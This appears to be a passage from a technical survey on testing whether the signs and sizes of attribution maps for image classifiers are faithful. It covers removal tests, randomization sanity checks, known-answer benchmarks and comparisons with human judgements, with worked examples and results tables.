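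| By signed value, highest first, or with negatives set to zero | Whether the most positive pixels support the class |
| By signed value, lowest first | Whether the most negative pixels count against the class |

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks features, so a method can score well without modelling counter-evidence. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network, AHA, to produce maps that do well on both measures. For the transformer ViT-B/16, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients. AHA is trained to match the map's values to target ranks between 0 and 1, so a value below zero has no particular meaning.

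### Comparing sums over random groups

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that uses the sizes of the map's values as well as their order. A map satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group G of n pixels,

Σ_{i in G} Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with the pixels in G set to 0).

The attributions of a group of n pixels must add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Occlusion satisfies this by construction when n = 1. When n is the total number of pixels, the property is the same as completeness.

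In the two-input network, a map can pass the test for one number of removed features, n, and fail for another. At (3, 1), occlusion gives (1, −3), which is correct for removing either input alone. It is wrong for the pair, because its values sum to −2 but removing both inputs lowers the score by 1. Integrated Gradients gives (3.75, −2.75), which sums to the correct value of 1 for the pair but is wrong for each input alone.

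None of the methods that Ancona and colleagues compare can pass the test for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so they measure how close each map comes to passing. For each input and value of n, they draw 100 random groups of n features and compute the Pearson correlation between the groups' attribution sums and the changes in the score. They do this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features and average the results over about 1,000 samples from each dataset.

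This correlation is a looser test than the definition. Adding 2 to every pixel's value adds the same amount to every group of n pixels, so the correlation doesn't change. The all-positive map (5, 1, 2, 1) therefore has a perfect correlation of 1 for groups of one, two or three pixels. Even the map of absolute values, (3, 1, 0, 1), has a correlation of 0.80. A map with every sign reversed would get −1, so the correlation does depend on signs, but it can't show whether the map puts zero in the right place. Checking that requires comparing the sums with the score changes directly.

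### Results on digits and photographs

Early results on small images were encouraging. When Ancona and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first from an MNIST digit, the score of the target class rose. In several networks, the Sensitivity-n correlation was close to 1 for at least some group sizes. They concluded that images can contain counter-evidence and that maps can show it correctly.

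The same experiment showed that the better map can depend on how many pixels you remove. For an image of a 0, Integrated Gradients gave high values to the space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. (Both methods give zero to any pixel stored as 0, so the background must have had some other value.) Removing occlusion's top pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much, but removing several together did. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell as the groups grew.

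The signs were much less reliable for photographs. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted the signs poorly, and their maps looked speckled. Those results are from 2017, and later work has only partly improved the signs.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, compared eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. One of the eight is their own method, Reveal-IG. Its path runs through distributions of noisy images, in which the noise gradually shrinks, instead of through single images as in Integrated Gradients. Each colour value starts out normally distributed around the average colour with a standard deviation of 1, and ends up centred on its true value with a standard deviation of 0.25. If G is the average logit over the noisy images, the attribution is

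Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt) dt,

where μᵢ is the mean of colour value i and ℓᵢ is the logarithm of its variance. The first term is the effect of moving the mean to the true colour, and the second is the effect of reducing the noise.

In a linear classifier, the noise averages out and the second term is zero, so the map equals Integrated Gradients with the mean colour as the baseline. In a deep network, the attributions add up to the change in the average logit. This generally differs from the clean photograph's logit minus a grey image's logit. A negative value means that gradually revealing the pixel lowered the average score of the noisy images.

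The table gives results for five of the methods. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided IG uses a path chosen to avoid noisy gradients. The columns marked "absolute" and "positive" show the insertion score minus the deletion score. Pixels are ranked by absolute value for "absolute", and negative values are set to zero before ranking for "positive".

| Method | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive | ResNet-50, Sensitivity-n | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive | ViT-B/16, Sensitivity-n |
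|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | −0.001 | 0.326 | 0.053 | −0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.377 | 0.495 | 0.081 |

Reveal-IG and Blur Integrated Gradients score nearly the same when pixels are ranked by absolute value. When the ranking uses only positive values, Reveal-IG scores almost three times as high as Blur Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and almost twice as high on ViT-B/16. Setting negative values to zero also raises Reveal-IG's own score, as you would expect if its negative pixels don't support the class.

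SmoothGrad does badly in removal tests whenever the sign matters. Its signs may still be right, because it measures sensitivity, which these tests don't check.

The Sensitivity-n results are weak for every method. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the score changes. Murphy and Shrestha don't report the group sizes, so this figure is hard to compare with those from the older experiments. Still, a user couldn't rely on these maps to predict how much the score will change when a random group of pixels is removed.

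Much of the improvement seems to come from the noise that remains at the end of the path. Reducing its standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256 lowered the correlation on ResNet-50 from 0.080 to 0.035, about the same as for Guided IG. Averaging over noisy images may help partly because the removal test also runs the network on damaged images.

The choice of fill could also have affected the comparison. The insertion and deletion tests used a blurred copy of the photograph, while Integrated Gradients used the mean colour as its baseline. Some of its signs may therefore have failed for the same reason as in the white-fill example. But Blur Integrated Gradients started from the same degree of blur as the test and still did poorly when the ranking used only positive values.

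Murphy and Shrestha also describe a test that uses both ends of a signed ranking. They reveal the features from highest to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and subtract the area under the second prediction curve from the area under the first. They used the test only on tabular data about bicycle rentals, house prices and wine, but it would work on images too. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from many random combinations of features, scored highest on all three datasets, with 1.01, 2.35 and 1.51. Reveal-IG scored 0.97, 2.18 and 1.44, while plain gradients scored 0.10, 0.02 and −0.59. A score below zero means reversing the signs would have given a better ranking.

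### When removal improves accuracy

Removing counter-evidence should sometimes correct a classifier's mistake. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) report such an improvement in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*. They trained small networks on MNIST and ranked the pixels by the gradient of the training loss. Pixels that would increase the loss if they became brighter ranked lowest.

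With all ten digits, the networks classified 99.0% of the intact images correctly. Setting the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels to the dataset's average value raised accuracy to 99.6%. Removing a random tenth instead lowered it to 98.4%, and ranking by the absolute value of the gradient left it at 99.0%, so the improvement depended on the sign. When pixels were ranked by gradient times input, accuracy was still 98.4% with 90% of the pixels removed.

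However, this is weaker evidence for signed maps than it seems. The loss depends on the true label, so the ranking does too, and removing pixels in that order can push the image towards the correct digit. In a version with only 0s and 1s, keeping two of the 784 pixels was enough for 99.5% accuracy. In the examples shown, these were central white pixels for a 1 and off-centre white pixels for a 0. A map for the predicted class, computed without the true label, wouldn't have this advantage.

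The fill made a large difference here too. Filling the removed pixels with the brightest value swapped the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. The swap follows from a first-order approximation, in which replacing xᵢ with a fill value r changes the loss by gᵢ·(r − xᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient. Since r − xᵢ is never positive with the darkest fill and never negative with the brightest, the same gradient leads to opposite predictions about the loss.

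### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they run the network on images unlike any it was trained on. Scattered grey or black pixels create fine, sharp patterns that rarely occur in photographs. Grabska-Barwińska notes that such patterns tend to destroy a network's performance wherever they appear in the image. A fall in the score may therefore have little to do with the evidence in the removed pixels.

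If the damage caused by removing pixels usually lowers the score, it makes positive values look correct and hides the rise that should follow when negative pixels are removed. A rise is therefore more convincing than a fall of the same size, but it isn't conclusive, because the filled pixels can form a shape that resembles the class.

The problem gets worse if someone designs a method to do well on the test. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained on pixel-level deletion and insertion could learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. To reduce this risk, they ranked whole regions during training, varied the grid between 7 and 28 regions per side, and penalized isolated peaks in the map.

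Hooker and co-workers proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which removes the top-ranked pixels from the data and retrains the classifier before measuring its accuracy. Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the classifier, but it requires a new training run for every attribution method and every amount of removal.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures something else. ROAR is closer to a test of informativeness, because a retrained network can use parts of the image that the original ignored, and the shape and position of the filled areas may still reveal the class. For example, if the original network used only one of two identical neighbouring pixels, a network retrained without that pixel can use the other, so accuracy may not fall even though the removed pixel contributed to the original network's output.

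Retraining is also poorly suited to testing signs, because it replaces the original network's weights, which are what a negative value describes. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues found that absolute gradients did slightly better than signed ones with retraining. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite without retraining.

Another response is to choose a less artificial fill. ROAD (Remove and Debias) estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and requires no retraining. Schinagl and colleagues report that their maps kept an advantage under ROAD, which makes it less likely that AHA did well only because the fills were crude.

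However, a realistic fill can leave the pixel's information in place. Gevaert and colleagues raise this concern about replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Like a blurred baseline, such a fill barely changes smooth areas, and it can make a map computed from a black or grey baseline fail the test even if the map's own signs are correct.

Grabska-Barwińska accepts the damage and tries to subtract its effect. She removes pixels until the network changes its prediction, and then records the share of the image's signal that has gone:

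e = 1 − ‖x_removed‖ / ‖x‖.

Here x_removed is the image after the removals, and the bars denote Euclidean length. She then repeats the test on the same image using maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps have similar textures and ranges of values, so the difference between the two results measures how much the correct map adds.

In VGG-16, this control changed the conclusions. Without it, the maps seemed equally good when she removed the highest-ranked pixels first, because removing about 4% of the signal changed the prediction whichever map she used, but they differed clearly when she removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. After she subtracted the results for maps from other images, both orders gave similar rankings of the maps. With her best map, she could remove 15% more signal before the prediction changed than with another image's map when she started with the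 lowest-ranked pixels, and 8% less when she started with the highest-ranked.

Subtracting the results of one removal order from those of the other did not cancel the damage. For maps from other images, the difference should have been zero, but it varied systematically between layers of the network.

The control needs several extra removal runs per image but no retraining. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, so another image's map may be partly right and make the correct map look less useful. A prediction can also change because a rival class's score rises, so the result doesn't isolate changes in the logit that the map explains. Since most of her comparisons used absolute values, they don't show whether the signs are correct.

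### Disagreement among removal scores

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most of the scores they used to rate the maps correlated only weakly with one another. The ranking of methods also varied between images and datasets. For example, DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most scores but lost on most MNIST images.

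Deletion, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fill, was fairly robust to the choice of fill. On ImageNet, deletion scores from constant, blurred and random fills had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with one another. Insertion scores from constant and random fills had a correlation of only 0.54, perhaps because fill makes up most of each image in that test.

Gevaert and colleagues found that removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first gave largely redundant information, and they suggest using only one order to save time. This seems to conflict with Grabska-Barwińska's results without her control, but the measures differ. Gevaert and colleagues average the logit over the first 15% of pixels removed, while Grabska-Barwińska removes pixels until the prediction changes. Signed maps need both orders because the highest values are meant to indicate support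 and the lowest counter-evidence, and a method could be right about one and wrong about the other.

In the more recent comparisons, a method's place also changes with the details of the test. On ResNet-50, Blur Integrated Gradients came first of eight methods when Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by absolute value, but fifth when they set negative values to zero. When Schinagl and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, MDA, which optimizes the ranking separately for each image, came fourth of ten on deletion but ninth on average drop, the loss of confidence when the image is multiplied by the map.

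Sensitivity-n is also noisy on large images, because 100 random groups are a tiny sample of the possible groups of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the measurement 100 times and found much less noise when they removed random groups of image regions instead. They describe a region's attribution as the average of its pixels' values, but their printed formula takes absolute values first, which would remove the signs. A test of a signed map should use the sum of the signed values in each region.

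A high score on one removal test is therefore poor evidence that a method is better in general. The relevant test for a claim that a region counts against a class is whether removing the region raises that class's logit.

### A protocol for testing signs and sizes separately

Parts of these tests can be combined to check the signs first and then the sizes, using the same logit and baseline as the map.

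1. Divide the image into about 100 regions and add up the signed values in each. Using regions reduces noise and creates fewer artificial fine patterns than removing scattered pixels.

2. Recompute the map for several slightly noisy copies of the image, and set aside any region whose sign keeps changing. Report how many regions you set aside, since a method could otherwise look accurate by giving only a few stable signs.

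3. Remove each remaining region from the intact image by itself, and record whether the logit rises or falls. Report the share of correct signs separately for positive and negative regions. If removal lowers the logit for 80% of all regions, a map with no negative values would be right 80% of the time. A negative region chosen at random would be right only 20% of the time, so that is the figure to beat for negative regions.

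4. Remove all the negative regions together, and compare the change in the logit with their total in the map. In a deep network, the two may differ even if every sign was correct in the previous step, because the regions can interact.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a control map that keeps this map's absolute values but takes its signs from another image's map. This adapts Grabska-Barwińska's control to signs. If the real map does no better than the control, its signs add nothing specific to the image.

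6. Test the sizes within each sign. Remove only the positive regions, first from largest to smallest and then from smallest to largest, and compare the two curves. Do the same for the negative regions. All the regions in each comparison have the same sign, so a difference between the curves depends on the sizes.

7. Repeat the procedure with a second fill, after recomputing the map with that fill as its baseline.

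Two wrong maps of the four-pixel image show why it helps to test signs and sizes separately. The map (3, 1, 0, 1) has the right sizes but fails step 3, because it gives pixels 2 and 4 positive values and removing either one raises the score. The map (1, −3, 0, −2) passes step 3 but fails step 4, because it predicts that removing both negative pixels will raise the score by 5, and the actual rise is 2.

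With 100 regions, step 3 takes at most 100 extra forward passes per image for each fill, far fewer than removing every pixel separately.

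## Testing the map against changed models and known answers

A removal test damages the image and keeps the network the same, but two other kinds of test leave the image intact. One changes the network and checks whether the map changes with it. The other sets up a task in which you already know which parts of the image matter.

### Replacing the trained weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) warns against judging attribution maps by eye, because maps from some popular methods look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier at all. The paper proposes a test to use instead.

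You compute the map for the trained network, then give the top layer new random weights, recompute the map for the same image and compare the two. You repeat this down the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until the network has lost everything it learned. A second version randomizes only one layer at a time, while the others keep their trained weights. A map that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network learned, so you can't use it to find out what that was.

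Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on small networks with MNIST digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized, and neither did the maps that combine it with Grad-CAM.

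For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the test result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers when they kept the signs, but it stayed high when they used absolute values. In the absolute-value maps, you could still make out the bird in the photograph after they had randomized several blocks of layers.

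In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The network's gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps differed from those of a network trained on the true labels mainly in their signs. The digit's shape was still clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might well mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

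### Why sizes survive and signs do not

Multiplying by the image is enough to produce this result. Suppose four fifths of an image's pixels are black, and two linear classifiers have unrelated random templates, each with as many positive weights as negative ones. Both maps are zero at every black pixel. If you take absolute values, those zeros fill the bottom four fifths of both rankings, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.98. If you keep the signs, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings, the other pixels fall above or below them independently in each ranking, and the expected correlation is 0.

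The effect should be weaker in photographs because they have few black pixels, but a bright pixel still tends to get a larger product than a dark one, whatever the weights are.

An absolute map can also hide a drastic change to the model. If you multiply the weights and biases of a network's last layer by −1, every logit changes sign, so the network ranks the classes in reverse order. Every nonzero value in the gradient × input map for a given class also changes sign, but the absolute values stay the same.

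Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Integrated Gradients passed when later work retested it with the signs kept. They suggest that taking absolute values may also have skewed the original results for other methods whose signs are meaningful.

### Objections to the test

A method can also pass for a bad reason. If a map were pure noise, it would change completely every time, and the test would reward it. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look. For two patches A and B at the same position, it is

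SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected index is smallest when the covariance is zero, which any unrelated noise achieves. The gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is why the noisiest methods get the best scores.

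SSIM can also overstate how similar two maps are. Two blank patches have a mean, variance and covariance of zero, so only the constants in the formula remain and the index is 1. Patches where the image multiplies both maps by zero therefore get a score of 1, even if the maps have opposite signs everywhere else.

Their second objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same after randomization. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers that the test randomizes. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a correct map gives that pixel a value near zero both before and after. In VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. LRP maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left out the lake and the grass.

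Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, add to this. After Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits for an image still correlated with the original ones. Since the network was still largely the same, its map should have changed little.

They also compared the randomization test with a removal test that replaces patches with blurred ones. In the removal test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, while the randomization test gave the reverse order. On this evidence, they reject the randomization test as a way to rank methods, but they don't reject the premise that a map should depend on the network's parameters.

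But their argument about preserved layers covers only part of the test. The cascade ends with every layer randomized, so no trained φ remains that could explain an unchanged map. Guided Backpropagation failed at that stage too. The argument does help explain how signed maps behave, because lower layers largely determine which pixels can have an effect, while upper layers can turn that effect from support into opposition. When upper layers are randomized, you should therefore expect a correct map to roughly follow this pattern, with attribution sizes partly preserved but signs changed.

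The noise objection is harder to answer, since random signs would pass a signed test. The earlier check with slightly noisy copies of the image can serve as a control. If the signed correlation between the trained network's maps for those copies is already close to zero, a fall to zero after randomization doesn't show that the signs depend on the weights. If the correlation is 0.9, the fall does show this, but it doesn't show that the signs are correct.

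The choice of task also matters. When a photograph contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will mark that object, whether or not the network has been trained. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to compare a network trained to name the digit, one trained to name the shape, and a random one. The trained networks' maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from the random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

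### Positive values only

Guided Backpropagation is one of several methods that favour positive values at some step. Some, such as Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, collect only positive gradients at one layer. Others, such as Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP, pass only positive values backwards. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) argues that favouring positive values is why these methods' maps show visually prominent parts of the image but hardly change when you randomize the parameters or choose a different class to explain.

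*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains how this happens. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases. A ReLU is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the image, so the average of the active units' weight vectors points roughly along the image. The true gradient sums these vectors with positive and negative output weights, so they can cancel. If you drop the negative terms, the remaining vectors all add with the same sign, and their sum moves closer to a copy of the image.

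In a small example of what happens to the sign, the input is (0, 1) and three active units have the weight vectors (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (−0.7, 0.7). The output is the first unit's activation minus the activations of the other two.

| | Score | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights +1, −1, −1 | −1 | (1.4, −1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Output weights −1, +1, +1 | 1 | (−1.4, 1) | (−0.7, 1.7) |

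Only the second input is nonzero, so it accounts for the whole score. This input lowers the score in the first network and raises it in the second. The gradient has the right sign in both networks, whereas Guided Backpropagation gives a positive value in both.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden units and random weights that favour no direction, the map approaches a scaled copy of the image. This holds without training, so randomizing the weights can't destroy the resemblance. A second theorem is a step towards deeper networks. It assumes that the hidden weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, and shows that a signal that already matches a layer's activations leads to a closer match with the input. The theory covers Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, but not ordinary gradient × input.

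They conclude that these maps show the input information that the network uses in its decision, but do not score the inputs. The first claim seems too generous. In the one-layer theorem, the map approaches the whole image whatever the output weights are, so it contains what passes through the active units, including information that had no bearing on the class. The second claim is well supported, so a red region in such a map doesn't mean that the region contributed evidence for the class.

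### Tests with a known answer

Randomization can show that a map depends on the network, but testing whether the map is right requires an image whose relevant features you already know.

Rao and colleagues (2022) arranged several images in a grid and controlled the network's connections so that only one cell could influence a given output. Any attribution in the other cells is then an error, however "importance" is defined.

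Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion always pass this test, because changing a disconnected pixel doesn't change the output, so they give it a value of exactly zero. A method like Grad-CAM can fail because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the activations everywhere by that average. A disconnected cell can therefore get a positive value if it activates the same channels. The test is good at catching methods that spread values too widely, but it is easy for a signed map to pass. It only requires zeros in the right cells, so a map that passes would still pass with every sign reversed.

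A test with a *planted feature* gives more information. The experimenter adds a mark to the training images and arranges the labels so that the network should learn to rely on it, then checks whether the map highlights it. The two-object images above are a mild form of this test, since the experimenter knows which object determines the label. The experimenter still has to verify that the network uses the mark, because it may solve the task another way. The next section covers studies with watermarks and synthetic suppressors, which also separate the features the network uses from the features that are informative about the label.

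To plant a *trojan*, someone trains the network to output a chosen class whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. The trigger's effect is strong and known, so the map for that class should be positive on the trigger. In a trojan benchmark that the researcher Stephen Casper has discussed, most attribution methods failed to beat a blank map.

How serious this failure is depends on the scoring. Suppose a trigger covers 2% of the image and the score is the average error per pixel against a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. A blank map has an error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a value of 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.049, which is a worse score even though the map clearly shows where the trigger is. But someone looking for an unknown trojan needs the trigger to stand out from the rest of the map, so the failure matters in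 practice even if the scoring exaggerates it.

Trojans test a map's positive values. You could test its negative values by training the network to rule out a class when a certain mark is present, confirming that erasing the mark raises that class's logit, and checking that the map is negative at the mark. You would then know the correct sign for counter-evidence in advance, which none of the tests above allow.

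### Dual-Polarity Precision

Real images have no planted answer, but some come with an outline of the object or diseased tissue. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) use these outlines to score positive and negative attributions together, expecting positive values inside the outline and negative values outside.

To compute their measure, Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), you split the map into its positive part and the size of its negative part. P_pos is the share of the positive total that lies inside the outline. P_neg is the share of the negative total that lies outside it. DPP is the average of the two:

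DPP = (P_pos + P_neg)/2.

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.)

If an annotator outlines pixels 1 and 2 for the four-pixel map (3, −1, 0, −1), all of the positive total lies inside the outline, so P_pos is 1. Half of the negative total lies outside, so P_neg is 0.5, and DPP is 0.75.

Reversing every sign in the map would give 0.25, so the measure does depend on the signs. Its meaning becomes clearer if you rearrange it:

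DPP = ½ + ½ · (share of positive total inside − share of negative total inside).

A map with randomly scattered values scores 0.5, because the shares of its positive and negative totals that fall inside the object's outline both equal the fraction of the image the outline covers. A map with 90% of its positive total and 90% of its negative total on the object also scores 0.5. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the map doesn't pick out the object or that it shows evidence for and against the class in the same place.

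Cedro and Chlebus scored five attribution methods on 11 networks, using chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). The table gives the range of scores across networks, excluding one network on the two datasets where it did not converge. Feature Permutation, a relative of occlusion, swaps 16 by 16 pixel patches between images and records the effect.

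| Dataset | Outline's average share of the image | Integrated Gradients | Feature Permutation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.495–0.503 | 0.510–0.614 | 0.097–0.134 |
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.499–0.504 | 0.453–0.509 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.500–0.502 | 0.494–0.502 | 0.007–0.010 |

For Integrated Gradients, the share of positive values inside the outline never differed from the share of negative values by more than about one percentage point, so the signs in these maps carried almost no information about where the outline was. Plain gradients did no better, but they measure sensitivity, so this test is a poor fit for them.

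Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its P_neg is zero and its DPP can't exceed 0.5. Random positive values would put a share of their total inside the outline equal to the fraction of the image it covers, so the right baseline for such methods is half that fraction. Cedro and Chlebus instead use a baseline of 0 and describe the results for pets as clearly above it. The corrected baseline for pets is about 0.149, and the lowest Grad-CAM score, 0.155, is barely higher. For pneumothorax the corrected baseline is 0.007, the same as the lowest scores in the table.

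Only Feature Permutation on the COVID-19 X-rays rose well above 0.5. Chest X-rays are roughly aligned, so a patch from another patient's X-ray may be a fairly realistic replacement, whereas a patch from another pet photograph could contain anything.

Some of the networks with low DPP scores classified almost perfectly. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax networks may rely on something outside the annotated tissue, such as imaging artefacts. DPP can't establish this, because it gives a low score both to a faithful map of a network that uses the background and to a poor map of a network that uses the lung.

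Their own randomization check rules out one explanation, which is that the maps ignored the networks. They gave ten randomly chosen layers new weights and computed 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For Integrated Gradients on a pretrained ResNet-50 this came to 0.994, so almost nothing of the original map was left. DPP for the same network was 0.500 on the pet photographs. The map depended heavily on the learned weights and still had no tendency to be positive on the animal. (Because the check uses the absolute correlation, it would report no change at all for a map whose signs had all flipped.)

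### Where counter-evidence lies

DPP rests on the assumption that counter-evidence lies outside the object. This is sometimes true, as with the zebra that was negative in the map for "tusker". A patch of healthy lung might likewise count against a disease elsewhere in the same image.

It is false in other cases from earlier sections. In the MNIST map of a 6 for class 1, the digit itself was the counter-evidence. Maximally tense images sometimes excited and inhibited a unit at the same place. The pet task has two classes, presumably cats and dogs, so the most likely evidence against "cat" is a doglike ear or muzzle, which is part of the animal.

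The pet results fit this reading, though they don't prove it. Cedro and Chlebus also took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the outline contains and measured what share fell inside it. For Integrated Gradients the share was 33% to 36%, compared with 30% expected by chance. The strongest support was therefore slightly concentrated on the animal, but DPP stayed at 0.5, as it would if the negative values were concentrated there too.

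Under these conditions, the measure can score a correct map lower than an incorrect one. The four-pixel map is exactly right but scored only 0.75. Changing pixel 2's value to 0 removes real evidence against the class, yet the resulting map, (3, 0, 0, −1), gets a perfect score of 1.

A high DPP score is a good sign if you have an independent reason to expect evidence against the class outside the outline, such as a second object. Without such a reason, it is safer to report P_pos and P_neg separately and to check the negative regions inside the outline by removing them. Positive values pose the same difficulty because, as Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge, relevant context can lie outside an annotation.

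### Agreement with human judgements

An outline shows where the object is, but people can also judge whether a region is evidence for or against something. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *IECLA*, collected such judgements for a system that edits photographs to change the emotion they evoke. The system must identify which regions support the present emotion, so that it can change them, and which oppose it, so that it can preserve them.

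They first measured removal effects. For each region, they blurred it and recorded how far an emotion classifier's probability fell, then subtracted the average fall from blurring other areas of similar size and position:

cᵢ = (fall from blurring region i) − (average fall from blurring comparable areas).

They then trained a second network to predict cᵢ from the intact image. Its predictions are signed attributions for whole objects, learned from interventions rather than computed from the classifier's gradients.

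The subtraction moves the zero point. Suppose blurring a child's face lowers the probability of "sadness" by 0.02, while blurring comparable areas lowers it by 0.05 on average. The face gets −0.03, even though blurring it lowered the probability. A negative value means that the region supports the class less than comparable regions do on average, and it may or may not count against the class.

To compare the predictions with human judgments, 40 annotators labelled regions in photographs, with one annotator per item. After filtering, 1,032 regions in 289 images remained. The rank correlation between the predicted and human signed values was 0.45. Guo and colleagues also trained three other predictors on the same removal effects with standard vision models, and the best of these reached 0.12. When three language models that can read images supplied the labels instead of people, the correlations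 were 0.49 to 0.53.

Sorting regions by sign was harder. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the system reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for the best competitor. If there were three classes (supporting, neutral and opposing), a method could reach 0.33 by identifying one perfectly and always confusing the other two. The system's ordering of regions agreed moderately with people's, but the sign it gave a particular region often differed from theirs.

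Guo and colleagues take the agreement on direction as support for reading negative values as real opposing evidence, but add that the comparison "does not establish an absolute causal polarity for every candidate region". The shifted zero is one reason for this caution. Another is that the annotators judged what makes a picture feel sad to a person, and a classifier may respond to something else. High agreement makes a map plausible to its readers, but if the classifier relied on a watermark, a correct map would differ from the annotators' judgments.

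The results also do not apply to gradient-based maps. All the signed methods compared were trained predictors, and the ordinary heatmaps, which had no negative values, were evaluated only on the unsigned measures.

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that asking people whether a map looks right reveals little. Forty reviewers rated heatmaps from 13 methods for accuracy and focus on a scale from −2 to 2, and the differences among the methods were not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues' own method averaged 1.075, and Ablation-CAM, an older method without signs, averaged 1.025. But when they compared the two methods with regions that annotators had marked, the rank correlation for importance was 0.50 for their own method and −0.22 for Ablation-CAM.

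## Whether a large value means the feature carries information about the class

Removal and randomization tests show how a map relates to the classifier, but they give little evidence about whether a highlighted region is informative about the class. A good classifier can give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about the class.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, give a very small example. A linear model has to predict a number y, which lies between −1 and 1, from two features:

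x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1).

The first feature is y + ε and the second is ε alone, where ε is noise unrelated to y. The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly, because subtracting the second feature from the first removes the noise. The second feature is a suppressor, since it helps recover y without containing any information about it. Kindermans and colleagues call the part that contains y the *signal* and the part that contains ε the *distractor*.

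| y | ε | Input | Weight × value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | 0.5 |
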